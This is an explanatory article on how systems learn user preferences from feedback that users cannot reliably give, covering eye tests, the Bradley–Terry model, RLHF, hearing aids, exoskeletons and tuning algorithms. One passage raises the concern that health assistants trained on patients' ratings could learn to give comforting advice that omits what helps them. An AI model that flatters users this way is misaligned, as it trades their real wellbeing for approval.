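# Learning user preferences from feedback that users cannot reliably give

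## How a system learns what a user prefers

A preference learner estimates what a user wants from the user's responses and changes its behaviour accordingly. Some hearing aids and robotic exoskeletons tune themselves this way, and developers train the language models behind chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. All of these systems rely on users to tell better results from worse ones, but users often cannot. An error may be too small to feel, or users may see the result clearly but be unable to judge whether it is good.

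Most people know the procedure from the optician's. The patient looks at a chart through a lens, and the examiner flips the lens over and asks "one or two?" *Retinal Image Simulation of Subjective Refraction Techniques* (Perches, Collados and Ares, 2016) describes the version that measures astigmatism, in which the eye bends light more strongly in one direction than in another. One side of the lens adds a little correction and the other takes a little away. The patient picks the less blurred image, the examiner raises the correction by a step, and they repeat this until both images look equally blurred.

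Patients having an eye test can't say what lens power they need, so the examiner asks them to compare two options, uses the response to revise an estimate of what suits the eye, and chooses the next lens from that estimate. *Evaluation of a New Algorithm‐Based Approach in Subjective Refraction* (Salah-Mabed, Péan and Gatinel, 2026) tested software that guides this process by dictating each question and using the answer to choose the next step. In 107 adults with healthy eyes, the overall lens power it found differed from an expert optometrist's by 0.01 dioptres on average. The dioptre is the unit of lens power, and test lenses usually come in steps of 0.25. For individual patients, the two results could differ by about half a dioptre in either direction.

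The loop can fail even when the patient answers carefully. Perches and colleagues simulated what the patient sees and found that if the examiner has set the basic focus wrongly, no strength of astigmatic correction makes the two images of a line of letters equally blurred. The examiner then never gets the signal to stop, and the prescription depends on who is judging the images.

### Utility, and the responses that bear on it

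The loop estimates utility, a number for how good an option is for the user, by the user's own standards. For a pair of glasses, utility would reflect how sharply the wearer sees and how comfortable the glasses are at the end of a working day. Nobody can measure utility directly, so a preference learner works from the user's responses. In a comparison, the user says which of two options is better. In a rating, the user gives one option a score, say from 0 to 100. In a correction, the user changes what the system did, for instance by turning a volume control or pushing a robot's arm onto a different path.

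*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula can cover many kinds of response if the learner treats each as a choice among options. In a comparison, the options are the two shown to the person. When a person corrects a robot by pushing its arm, the options are all the pushes they could have given. Switching a robot off is also a choice, since the person could have let it carry on. The options in a comparison are known, but for the other responses the designer has to guess them, and if the guess is wrong, the learner draws the wrong conclusion from a sensible act.

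### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard formula for comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo devised it in the 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If options A and B have utilities u_A and u_B, then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

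where P(A over B) is the probability that the user picks A. The coefficient β measures how closely the user's choices follow the utilities. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the user picks the better option almost every time.

Suppose lens A is worth 2.0 to a patient, lens B is worth 1.5, and β is 2. Then β times the difference is 1, and the patient picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. The remaining 27% is the flip rate, the probability that a recorded comparison reverses the user's true preference. A more reliable patient with β = 8 would pick A 98% of the time, while one with β = 0.2 would pick it 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

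The learner uses the formula to infer utilities from responses. It starts with a probability for each possible set of utilities, and after each response it raises the probability of the sets that made that response likely. Suppose the examiner knows that one lens beats the other by 0.5 but doesn't know which. With β = 2, one answer favoring A raises the probability that A is better from 50% to 73%, a second raises it to 88%, and a third to 95%. The value of β therefore determines how much each answer counts. If software assumed β = 8 for the patient whose true β is 0.2, it would be 98% sure after one answer, when it should be only 52.5% sure. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that overestimating β is particularly harmful, and that learners do better when they estimate it.

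Estimating β is difficult because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. Halving β and doubling every utility leaves all the predictions unchanged. If a patient splits fifty-fifty between two lenses, the lenses may be equally good, or the patient may be unable to see the difference between a good one and a poor one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that to tell these cases apart, the learner needs a calibration set of options whose utilities are already known.

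The model's second limit is that it puts all options on a single scale, so it cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives rock, paper, scissors as a simple example where no set of scores reproduces the results.

### Reward models and RLHF

No one can compare every answer a language model could produce, so developers collect human comparisons on a sample and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual procedure. Annotators, people who judge outputs for the developer, choose between two answers to the same question. The developers fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula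 so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. Then they adjust the language model by trial and error towards answers that score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the model they started with. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, uses the same formula without a separate reward model.

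RLHF is now one of several training methods. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes training on feedback that other AI models generate, and on rewards that a program can check, as in mathematics and coding. Human comparisons are still in use. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve its models.

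RLHF differs from the eye test in two important ways. The patient will wear the glasses, but the annotator usually judges answers that other people will rely on. The reward model also scores answers that no one compared, so a mistake in the comparisons spreads to questions that no annotator saw.

### Three reasons why feedback fails

Feedback is unreliable when it often differs from the response the user would give if they could fully see the relevant difference. The simplest reason is that the user can't perceive it. For example, eyes have a depth of focus, which *A Review of Depth of Focus* defines as the range of focusing error over which a person detects no blur. Sensitivity varies between patients. *Comparisons of objective and subjective refraction with and without cycloplegia* cites a study in which 95% of patients noticed lens changes smaller than 0.25 dioptres, but only 44% noticed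 changes smaller than 0.125. The size of change that a person detects at a fixed rate above chance is called the just-noticeable difference. If patients are asked to choose between two lenses a tenth of a dioptre apart, many will be guessing, and most will still say "one" or "two".

In other cases the user can see the output but cannot judge it. Liu and colleagues reproduce an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer, which was right, since Ramaphosa had succeeded Zuma in 2018. An annotator who did not know that could compare the answers only by their style. They might prefer the careful tone or the short, confident reply, but neither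 preference would be evidence about who was president.

A user may also have no settled preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases in PRISM where one person had rated the same exchange more than once. One annotator rated a model's offer of help in reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the greeting scores as reflecting no preference, and the Kanye scores as reflecting a preference the annotator formed on the spot, judging the answer balanced the first time and evasive the second. They put 25 of 44 such cases in the first group and 14 in the second. Because they chose only cases where the scores differed by at least 15 points, the counts don't show how common the problem is among ratings in general.

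The learner records each of these answers as a choice or a number, with nothing to mark it as a guess. The problems behind them need different remedies, though. A larger step between lenses would help the patient who cannot see the difference, but the annotator who does not know who governs South Africa needs to look it up. The person rating "Hello" may have no true preference to recover, in which case the flip rate is meaningless because there is nothing for the recorded answer to reverse.

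### Random and systematic error

Random errors favour neither option, so they average out over many answers. They are common in eye tests. Salah-Mabed and colleagues cite data on 40 people in which repeated tests of the same person agreed only to within about half a dioptre either way, or two lens steps. In *Exploring the do-it-yourself approach in subjective refraction*, where patients measured their own eyes with little help from a clinician, the corresponding figure was 0.38 dioptres. If the errors are independent, averaging four tests halves the scatter.

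Averaging repeated answers does not remove systematic errors, because they fall in the same direction each time. In an eye test for short-sightedness, a lens that is too weak blurs distant letters, and the patient reports the blur. When the lens is slightly too strong, a young eye can compensate by focusing as though on something near, so the letters stay sharp and the patient's answers don't reveal the error. This is why examiners start with weaker lenses and stop at the weakest one that gives the best vision, a rule set out in *Short-Term Residual Myopic Bias* (Iwata, 2026). The study also measured how long the extra focusing lasts. Twenty young adults looked for ten seconds through a lens half a dioptre too strong or half a dioptre too weak, and then through the right one. Five seconds later, an instrument measured their eyes as 0.15 dioptres more short-sighted after the strong lens than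 after the weak one. By 30 seconds the difference was negligible. These measurements did not rely on participants' answers, so they show a bias in the eye's focus and only suggest one in what patients report.

A low β describes random error well. It cannot describe a lean strong enough to reverse the choice, because no positive β makes the worse option the more likely pick. To represent that, the formula needs an extra term for the bias, b:

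P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B + b)))

In the earlier lens example, where A is better by 0.5 and β = 2, setting b to −1 means the patient picks the better lens only 27% of the time. As answers accumulate, a learner that leaves out b grows steadily more certain that B is better. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* reports that a learned β gives a workable approximation to many known systematic biases. That is plausible when the bias weakens the link between choices and utilities. When the bias reverses the answer, as it does here, a learned β can make the learner less confident in that answer but cannot correct it.

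The two kinds of error can also occur together. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. If inconsistency were only noise, we would expect no gap. The comparison does not show which half was right about the harm.

### When an imperceptible error matters

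Sometimes an error that users cannot perceive does not need correcting. Suppose a patient is comparing two lenses and the focusing error lies within the patient's depth of focus. If all that matters is whether the chart looks sharp at that moment, the patient who says "the same" is correct, because utility depends on the user's own standards and the lenses are equal by those standards. A system that kept tuning would waste the patient's time.

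A difference too small for a user to judge reliably can still matter if its effects accumulate. Suppose a slightly wrong lens reduces its wearer's utility by 0.01 units a day. With β = 2, a patient who compared it with the right lens based on one day's difference would choose correctly 50.5% of the time, and it would take roughly 38,000 answers to distinguish that rate from chance. If the losses simply add up, they reach 3.65 units over a year, and a patient who could compare the two years side by side would choose correctly more than 99.9% of the time. An eye test cannot offer that comparison, because the patient judges each lens only at that moment.

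Opticians see some of these delayed verdicts when customers bring their glasses back. In a study of such complaints cited by Beesley, Davey and Elliott (2025) in *Subjective refraction and prescribing styles used by UK optometrists*, 83% of the rechecks that concerned the prescription came from errors in testing or prescribing, and 17% from patients who failed to adapt to accurate glasses. So these customers were usually right that something was wrong, although the test had not revealed it. The figures do not measure how often patients guess, because they cover only people who complained, and Beesley and colleagues trace much of the trouble to examiners' poor technique.

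The hardest errors to catch are those that harm users without their seeing the cause. Iwata lists eye strain and headache among the possible effects of too strong a minus lens. A wearer with a headache but perfectly sharp vision has little reason to suspect the glasses, and may blame work or lack of sleep. Waiting for a complaint does not help much, because any complaint would be about something else. Ghafouri and colleagues raise a similar worry about health assistants, which could learn to say what patients find comforting in the moment at the expense of what helps them over time. A patient can judge accurately how comforting the advice was and still not know what it left out. A system trained on that judgement learns to give advice that seems better to the patient, and the patient's high ratings do not correct the omission.

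## What users can and cannot perceive

Patients who can easily distinguish two lenses that differ by a full dioptre make more mistakes as the difference shrinks, until they are guessing. Psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how physical differences relate to what people perceive, describes this decline with a curve called the psychometric function.

### The psychometric function

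To measure the curve, an experimenter presents many pairs that differ by known amounts and asks each time which one is greater: louder, heavier or more tiring. A common formula for the answers is

P(B judged greater) = λ + (1 − 2λ)/(1 + exp(−βx))

where x is the amount by which B really exceeds A, and β sets how quickly the answers improve as the difference grows. The lapse rate λ covers mistakes that have nothing to do with the size of the difference, such as those of a person who wasn't paying attention. With λ at 0.02, a common choice, the formula gives 50% when A and B are equal and levels off at 98% when B is far greater. Without the lapse rate, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with a physical difference in place of a difference in utility.

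Researchers often set the just-noticeable difference (JND) at the point where the curve reaches 75% correct. Setting the formula to 0.75 and solving for x gives

JND = ln((0.75 − λ)/(0.25 − λ))/β

which comes to 1.155/β when λ is 0.02. Nothing sudden happens at this point. On the same curve, a person is right 89% of the time about a difference of two JNDs, 63% of the time about half a JND, and 53% of the time about a tenth of one.

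Some researchers define the JND by d′ ("d-prime") instead. The same sound makes a slightly different impression each time, and d′ is the average gap between the impressions two sounds make, divided by the spread of the impressions a single sound makes. At a d′ of 1, a listener who has to pick the louder of two sounds is right 76% of the time, so the two definitions nearly agree. But a listener with the same d′ who has to say whether two sounds are the same or different is right only about 55% of the time, because two identical sounds also make slightly different impressions.

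Lapses are a separate problem for a preference learner because they persist even when the difference between options is large. Researchers often blame inattention, but *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* attributes lapses to subjects sometimes trying the less promising option to learn what it yields. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, which draws on the choices of rats, proposes that the same pattern can arise when earlier trials influence the next choice. Poor sensitivity can also look like lapsing, since a person with a very large JND will fail even on the easiest pair in the test. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs differences large enough for accuracy to level off.

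### Indifference is not equality

Economists traditionally treated two options as equally good if a person had no preference between them. They also assumed that indifference is transitive, so someone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, must be indifferent between A and C. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) dropped that assumption because people cannot perceive differences in utility perfectly.

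*Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (Suzuki, 2010) reproduces his example, which starts with someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. There are 401 cups of coffee, numbered from 0 to 400. Cup 0 contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so cup 400 contains five. Nobody can taste a difference of a hundredth of a cube, so the drinker is indifferent between every cup and its neighbour. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between cup 0 and cup 400, but by assumption the drinker prefers cup 0.

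Luce's replacement is the semiorder, a ranking in which a preference appears only once the gap in utility is large enough. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes later proved that, for a finite set of options, preferences form a semiorder exactly when some utility function u and some positive threshold δ satisfy

x is preferred to y if and only if u(x) > u(y) + δ

Semiorders obey three rules, which all follow from the threshold δ. Nobody prefers an option to itself, because its utility can't exceed itself by δ. If w beats x and x beats y, then w's utility exceeds y's by more than 2δ, so any fourth option z must lose to w or beat y. And if w beats x and y beats z, then w beats z or y beats x. The two winning margins add up to more than 2δ, and swapping the losers doesn't change the total, so at least one of the new margins must exceed δ.

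So a preference learner can't take "no difference" to mean that two options have equal utility. If it did, it would give all 401 cups the same score. But it can sometimes still work out which of two seemingly equal options is better. Suppose the drinker needs a gap of more than 30 cups to have a preference. Cups 0 and 20 then seem equally good, but the drinker prefers cup 0 to cup 40 and is indifferent between cup 20 and cup 40. The learner can infer from the comparisons with cup 40 that cup 0 is better than cup 20, although the drinker can't tell when tasting the two together.

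Luce called his threshold "non-statistical", which is its main simplification, because real answers follow a gradual curve. If 30 cups were one JND on the psychometric function above, a drinker forced to choose between neighbouring cups would pick the better one about 51% of the time. An answer of "no difference" loses this slight tendency, while a forced choice keeps it, along with a lot of noise. According to *Threshold Luce Rules* (Horan, 2018), Luce proposed two theories of imperfect utility discrimination in the late 1950s. The other theory is probabilistic and reduces to the Bradley–Terry model for choices between two options.

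### What hearing-aid users can hear

A hearing aid amplifies some frequencies more than others. The amount of amplification, in decibels, is the gain. Audiologists first set the gain in each frequency band with a formula based on a hearing test, then adjust it in response to what the patient reports. Their software allows steps of 1 dB or less. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer, in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises*, measured how large a step must be for patients to hear it.

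In one study, 38 people with hearing loss, 18 of whom used hearing aids, listened to pairs of half-second bursts of speech-shaped noise, a steady hiss with the average frequency content of speech. The noise was amplified to suit each person's hearing. Half the pairs were identical. In the others, one burst had extra gain, either in one frequency band or across all frequencies. Listeners pressed "same" or "different" and then saw whether they were right. The just-noticeable difference (JND), defined as the gain increase that produced a d′ of 1, had a median of 2.8 dB for a single band. Most of these bands were an octave wide, with the top frequency double the bottom one. The JND was 4.5 dB for the lowest band and 1.5 dB for an increase across all frequencies.

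Patients in a clinic usually listen to a voice, and changes in a voice are harder to hear than changes in a steady noise. Caswell-Midwinter and Whitmer (2019), in *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech*, repeated the test with 41 people who had all worn hearing aids, playing the same short sentence twice. For octave-wide bands, the median just-noticeable difference (JND) rose to 6.3 dB at 250 Hz, 6.7 dB at 1,000 Hz and 9.6 dB at 4,000 Hz. Increases across two neighbouring octaves were easier to detect, and an increase across all frequencies had a JND of 2.0 dB. Unlike steady noise, a sentence has little energy in any one band at any given moment, especially at high frequencies.

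A 1 dB step at 4,000 Hz is about a tenth of a just-noticeable difference (JND). Since sensitivity (d′) grows roughly in proportion to the size of the change, a typical listener who had to say which of two versions of a sentence had more gain in that band would be right about 53% of the time. That figure is for good conditions, with headphones, a quiet booth and less than half a second between the two versions.

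Listeners also varied widely around these averages. At 4,000 Hz, the middle half had JNDs between 7.3 and 12.4 dB. Neither age nor experience with hearing aids predicted performance, and the hearing test predicted it only for the increases that covered the two highest bands. An audiologist would therefore have to measure a patient's JND rather than infer it from the hearing test.

### Hearing a difference and having a preference

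Detecting a change is easier than deciding whether it is an improvement. In a follow-up experiment, 32 of the listeners from the speech study heard a sentence twice, once with their usual gain and once with the gain in a low, middle or high band raised or lowered by 4, 8 or 12 dB. They judged each change ten times, saying whether the second version was better, worse or no different. The preference threshold was the change at which "better" and "worse" together made up 55% of the answers, which matches a d′ of 1 in the same-or-different task.

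| Frequencies changed | JND for an increase | Preference threshold, increase | Preference threshold, decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.7 dB | 5.3 dB | 4.3 dB |
| Middle | 3.8 dB | 6.3 dB | 8.1 dB |
| High | 6.8 dB | 9.0 dB | 12.0 dB |

These are medians, and each band covers about two octaves. For increases, the preference threshold was about 2 dB above the JND. But a listener's JND did not significantly predict their preference threshold, so a system could not rely on measurements of what someone can hear to predict how big a change they need before they care about it.

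The experiment counted a judgement as reliable if the listener gave the same answer at least seven times out of ten. Someone answering at random would meet this standard about 6% of the time. On average, listeners met it for 65% of the changes. This is a moderate figure, and it somewhat overstates what they could hear, since consistently answering "no different" also counted as reliable. All 32 listeners were reliable about the 4 dB cut at high frequencies because they kept saying it made no difference. They also kept saying there was no difference when the two sentences were identical, so there was little sign of a placebo effect in these trials.

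Some of the variation was real disagreement between listeners. When the bass went up by 12 dB, half the listeners reliably called the result better and a quarter reliably called it worse. A learner that pooled their answers would find a mild preference for more bass. That would be wrong for the quarter who disliked it, and collecting more answers would not correct the error.

Listeners' verbal descriptions were even less reliable than their preferences. After each "better" or "worse", listeners chose one of six descriptions, such as "muffled", "hollow" and "tinny", or "none of the above". They were consistent with themselves for only 46% of the changes. Agreement between listeners was 0.01, compared with 0.25 for their preferences, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The rules for counting an answer as reliable differed slightly between the two tasks, so the 46% is not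 strictly comparable with the 65% for preferences, but this difference is unlikely to explain why listeners agreed so little.

This is a problem for hearing-aid fitting, because manufacturers' software includes tables of expert advice that translate complaints into adjustments. Audiologists surveyed for one such table took "hollow" to mean too much gain at low frequencies, but listeners in the experiment used the word mostly when the low frequencies had been turned down, so following the advice would have made the problem worse. Listeners couldn't replay a sentence and could choose only one description for it, which probably exaggerated the disagreement. Even so, an audiologist whose patient complains of a "hollow" sound would do better to try both raising and lowering the low-frequency gain than to trust the table.

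Users can still arrive at a reasonable setting on their own. *Over-the-counter hearing aids and integrated health-monitoring sensors*, a review, describes a one-month field trial in which users adjusted their hearing aids with two control wheels. They ended up within 1.8 dB of an audiologist's settings overall and within 5.6 dB in each band, and did as well on clinical measures of benefit and on understanding speech in noise. These gaps are close to the JNDs for speech. Users seem able to get close to the right setting, and the remaining error did no measurable harm. They also had a month of everyday listening to judge by, whereas listeners in the laboratory had a sentence of about five words.

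### What exoskeleton users can feel

Powered exoskeletons push on a person's legs or hips to make walking easier. Developers usually judge them by metabolic rate, the rate at which the wearer burns energy, which they calculate from the wearer's breath. *Can humans perceive the metabolic benefit provided by augmentative exoskeletons?* (Medrano, Thomas and Rouse, 2022) tested whether wearers can feel when an exoskeleton lowers their metabolic rate.

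Medrano and colleagues had ten healthy adults walk on a treadmill with a motorised exoskeleton on each ankle. Every two minutes the timing, strength and duration of the push changed at random, which raised or lowered the walker's metabolic rate. The walker then gave a thumbs up or thumbs down to say whether the effort was higher than before. Eight of the ten gave 100 answers each, over several days. The researchers compared the answers with the measured metabolic rates and fitted a psychometric function to each person's answers, with the lapse rate fixed at 0.02.

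The average just-noticeable difference (JND) was a 22.7% change in metabolic rate. Across published studies from the previous decade, exoskeletons had reduced metabolic rate by about 9.6% on average. On the average curve, a wearer would judge a change of that size correctly about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Individual JNDs varied widely around the average, from 6.4% to 69.9%, and three of the ten walkers had JNDs below 9.6%. By the same formula, the most sensitive walker would be right about a 9.6% change 84% of the time, and the least sensitive 54% of the time. Medrano and colleagues found no significant link between JND and fitness, though ten people are too few to rule one out.

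The estimates are rough. Each person gave fewer than the roughly 300 answers normally used to fit such a curve, which widened the uncertainty by about 60%. The figure of 69.9% is also almost exactly the 70% ceiling that the analysis imposed, so it can only be read as "very large". The main finding doesn't depend on this ceiling, and moving it to 60% or 80% changed the average JND by less than one percentage point. An earlier cycling study implied a JND of about 10%, but cyclists can feel pedal resistance directly and may have been judging that.

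People's bodies may register more than people can report. In other experiments, walkers adopted more efficient gaits when the saving was only about 5%, well below the average JND. Medrano and colleagues suggest that walkers make this adjustment using signals they aren't aware of. If they are right, a system could learn something from how people walk that it couldn't learn by asking them. However, people did not always find the efficient gait without prompting. Wearers may also notice a saving after hours of use that they miss in two minutes, but the experiment could not show this.

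### What one answer is worth

Information theory puts a number on how little a near-guess tells the learner. One bit is the information that settles a question with two equally likely answers. If a user is right with probability p, one answer carries

I = 1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, assuming that the learner starts with no idea which option is better and that mistakes are equally likely in both directions. At p = 0.61, this gives 1 − 0.965, or 0.035 bits. An answer at the JND, where p is 0.75, carries 0.19 bits, more than five times as much.

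The learner can repeat the question and take the majority answer. After n independent answers, the number of correct ones averages np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). For the majority to be right 95% of the time, that average must sit 1.645 standard deviations above n/2, since a normal curve has 5% of its area below that point. Solving for n gives

n ≈ 2.71 p(1 − p)/(p − 0.5)²

The table applies this to an exoskeleton wearer with the average JND. The last column uses the experiment's pace of nine comparisons per 20 minutes of walking.

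| Change in metabolic rate | Correct answers | Bits per answer | Answers for a 95% reliable majority | Walking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.7% | 75% | 0.19 | 8 | 18 minutes |
| 9.6% | 61% | 0.035 | 53 | 2 hours |
| 1.6% | 52% | 0.001 | 1,700 | 63 hours |

The normal curve gives approximate counts of 8 and 53 answers. The exact counts, using odd numbers to avoid ties, are 9 and 55. Settling the matter completely would take more than the 29 answers obtained by dividing one bit by 0.035, because repeated answers to the same question partly duplicate each other. A learner can save effort by stopping as soon as one option is seven answers ahead. At p = 0.61, this rule is slightly more than 95% reliable and takes about 29 answers on average, though an unlucky run can take much longer.

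Small differences take many answers to detect because the psychometric function is almost a straight line near zero. Halving the difference halves the user's margin over chance, and since the formula squares that margin, the learner needs four times as many answers. The learner therefore needs far fewer answers to make the first large corrections to a badly adjusted device than to make the last small ones. The 9.6% row compares wearing an exoskeleton with not wearing one, but two reasonable settings of the same device may differ by much less.

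All of these counts assume that the answers are independent, meaning that a mistake on one does not make a mistake on the next more likely. Real answers often are not independent. In the treadmill experiment, each two-minute stretch served as the second half of one comparison and the first half of the next, so misjudging one stretch could make two answers wrong. Wearers also get tired, and they may remember what they said last time and stick to it.

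Even weak dependence between answers greatly limits how much repeating a question helps. If every pair of answers has a correlation of 0.05, no number of answers is worth more than 20 independent ones. At 61% correct, the majority would level off at about 84% reliability by the same approximation, so the learner could never reach 95% by repeating the question to that wearer. Spreading the questions over several days might help if tiredness or a remembered verdict links the answers.

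Hearing-aid users can answer much faster than people on a treadmill. In the preference experiment, listeners made 105 comparisons in about 20 minutes. But a listener who is correct 53% of the time would need to give about 780 independent answers to establish which of two settings 1 dB apart at 4,000 Hz has more gain. At the experiment's pace, that would take two and a half hours for one step in one band, and the answers would not show which setting the listener prefers.

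## What a tuning system does when the user is guessing

When a user's answers are little better than guesses, a system's behavior depends on its update rule, the procedure that turns each answer into the next setting. Hill climbing tries a small change to the current setting and keeps it if the user says it is better. A knockout tournament compares settings in pairs and advances the winners until one is left. A Bayesian learner uses each answer to update its probabilities for the possible utilities, as the examiner did in the lens example. If the user is guessing, a system may stall, drift at random, settle on a setting that won by luck, or follow a habit of the user's that is unrelated to the settings.

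### Stalling

Hill climbing stalls when the steps are too small and the user may answer "no difference". A listener who needs a change of 9 dB before having a preference will answer "no difference" to every 1 dB step, up or down, so the gain stays where it started. This does no harm if the starting gain was nearly right, but the listener gives the same answers if it was 8 dB too low. A program that stops after ten "no difference" answers in a row would report success in both cases, and the second would be false convergence.

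A Bayesian learner with the correct noise setting also hardly changes its estimates. If the user is purely guessing, its probabilities stay where they began, but unlike the stalled hill climber's output, they show how uncertain the result is. If the user is right 53% of the time, a learner that stops as soon as it reaches a 95% probability that one of two settings is better still needs about 380 answers on average, and most users would give up first.

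### Random drift

If the system removes the "no difference" button and forces a choice, the hill climber starts to move. Suppose each trial offers a 1 dB change, up or down at random, and a guessing user accepts half of the offers. The gain then rises by 1 dB with probability 1/4, falls by 1 dB with probability 1/4, and otherwise stays the same, so the average squared change per trial is 1/2. Because the trials are independent, the average squared displacement after 100 trials is 50. The typical (root-mean-square) displacement is √50, or about 7 dB, even though the user couldn't hear any single step. About three in ten users would end up at least 8 dB from where they started.

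In an octave band around 1,000 Hz, 7 dB is roughly one just-noticeable difference for speech. Many users could therefore tell the final setting from the original if they compared the two directly, but in this procedure they only compare neighbouring settings.

Few users guess at every setting, since each step matters more to them as the gain moves further from what suits them. If their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the long-run result has a simple form. Over a long period, the system must move from setting A to a neighbouring setting B as often as it moves back. The time it spends at A, multiplied by the chance that the user accepts B, therefore equals the time it spends at B multiplied by the chance that the user accepts A. Substituting the Bradley–Terry formula gives

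(time at B)/(time at A) = exp(β(u_B − u_A))

so the system favours better settings but never stops wandering. Suppose utility falls with the square of the distance from the best setting, and the user would pick the best setting over one 10 dB away 75% of the time. A system that starts at the best setting will typically be 5.5 dB away from it after 100 trials, and the figure levels off at 6.7 dB. With a pure guesser it would keep growing, reaching 14 dB after 400 trials.

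Restoring the "no difference" button reduces drift but does not eliminate it. In *The effect of stimulus duration on preferences for gain adjustments* (2021), 29 adults with hearing-aid experience compared successive passages of a Sherlock Holmes audiobook. When the gain had not changed, they called the second passage better or worse 16% of the time. In an earlier experiment that played the same sentence twice, the figure was 6%. The listeners may have heard real differences, because the two passages contained different words. The same thing happens in a clinic, where the patient judges an adjustment by listening to the audiologist's voice, which also varies. If that 16% split evenly between "better" and "worse", a hill climber would accept 8% of its proposed changes and drift by about 2.8 dB in 100 trials.

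### Lucky winners

A knockout tournament always produces a winner, even when the user can't tell any of the settings apart. With 16 settings, one of them has to win four comparisons in a row, so the winner's record is not evidence of its quality, even though a guesser would give any particular setting four straight wins only one time in 16. A user who picks the best setting over each rival 61% of the time will choose it as the winner in only 14% of tournaments, and one who does so 75% of the time will choose it in 32%.

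A Bayesian learner makes a similar mistake if it overestimates how reliable the user's answers are. Suppose the software assumes that the user is right 90% of the time and stops once it is 95% sure which of two settings is better. Each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen setting by nine, so a lead of two answers makes the software 98.8% sure. A guessing user reaches that lead after four answers on average, and the software then picks the better setting only half the time. Requiring more certainty barely helps. A lead of four answers would make the software 99.98% sure, and a guesser reaches that after 16 answers on average.

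A setting can also get the highest rating by chance. If a user rates ten equally good settings once each, the highest rating will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations of the rating noise above the true value. A developer who uses that rating to measure the benefit of tuning will report an improvement even though there was none.

### Habits that have nothing to do with the settings

Guesses with a small bias can do more damage than purely random ones. Suppose a system compares a slightly quieter setting with a slightly louder one and moves the gain 1 dB towards whichever the user chooses. The user can't hear the difference but picks the second sound 55% of the time. If the louder setting always comes second, the gain rises by 0.1 dB per trial on average, or 10 dB after 100 trials and 40 dB after 400. Between those two points, the random scatter grows only from 10 dB to 20 dB. In practice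 the sound would become unpleasant well before 400 trials, and the user would stop guessing.

A habit of always picking the second option affects the other rules differently. In a tournament that runs through a fixed list of settings, the last one wins. A hill climber that always plays the new setting second will accept every new setting, so its typical drift over 100 trials grows from 7 dB to 10 dB. A Bayesian learner that doesn't model the bias will infer that the user likes whatever tends to come second.

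If a guessing user tends to choose the first or the second setting presented, putting the quieter and louder settings in random order turns this bias into random error. The system still drifts, but no longer in one direction. Random ordering does not correct a bias towards the settings themselves, such as a liking for anything louder.

*Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects* (2024) cites evidence of an order effect among new hearing-aid users, who tend to prefer whichever pair they tried most recently, but not among experienced users. New users' devices also need the most tuning.

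### The self-torturer

Random drift tends to cancel out across users because the offers go both ways. The philosopher Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990, reprinted 1994) describes a person whose offers all go one way. The person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body, with 1,001 settings from 0 (off) to 1,000, and nobody can feel the difference between neighbouring settings. Once a week the wearer may advance the dial by one and receive $10,000, but may never turn it back. Every advance looks worth taking. By setting 1,000 the wearer has $10 million and is in so much pain that they would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

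The wearer prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but also prefers 0 to 1,000. A hill climber that compared only neighbouring settings would go all the way to 1,000, and the wearer's answers would support every step. Quinn's wearer has better information because each week includes a free period for trying distant settings, but the difficulty is deciding how to use that information.

One reply is that neighbouring settings do differ in how much they hurt. Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a version by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy. The wearer samples the settings many times in varying order and describes the pain each time. One setting might be "moderately painful" on 3.7% of trials and the next on 4%. The wearer should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money no longer makes up for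 it. These percentages are again points on a psychometric function. Ordering those two settings correctly with 95% reliability would take about 22,000 descriptions of each.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that this reply gives the wrong advice about single choices. If there is a tipping point, a person whose pain is already at that level should refuse a large sum for one imperceptible worsening, even when no further offers will follow. Most people would think it reasonable to accept. They also argue that if each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, every choice to smoke is identical, so no particular cigarette is the tipping point.

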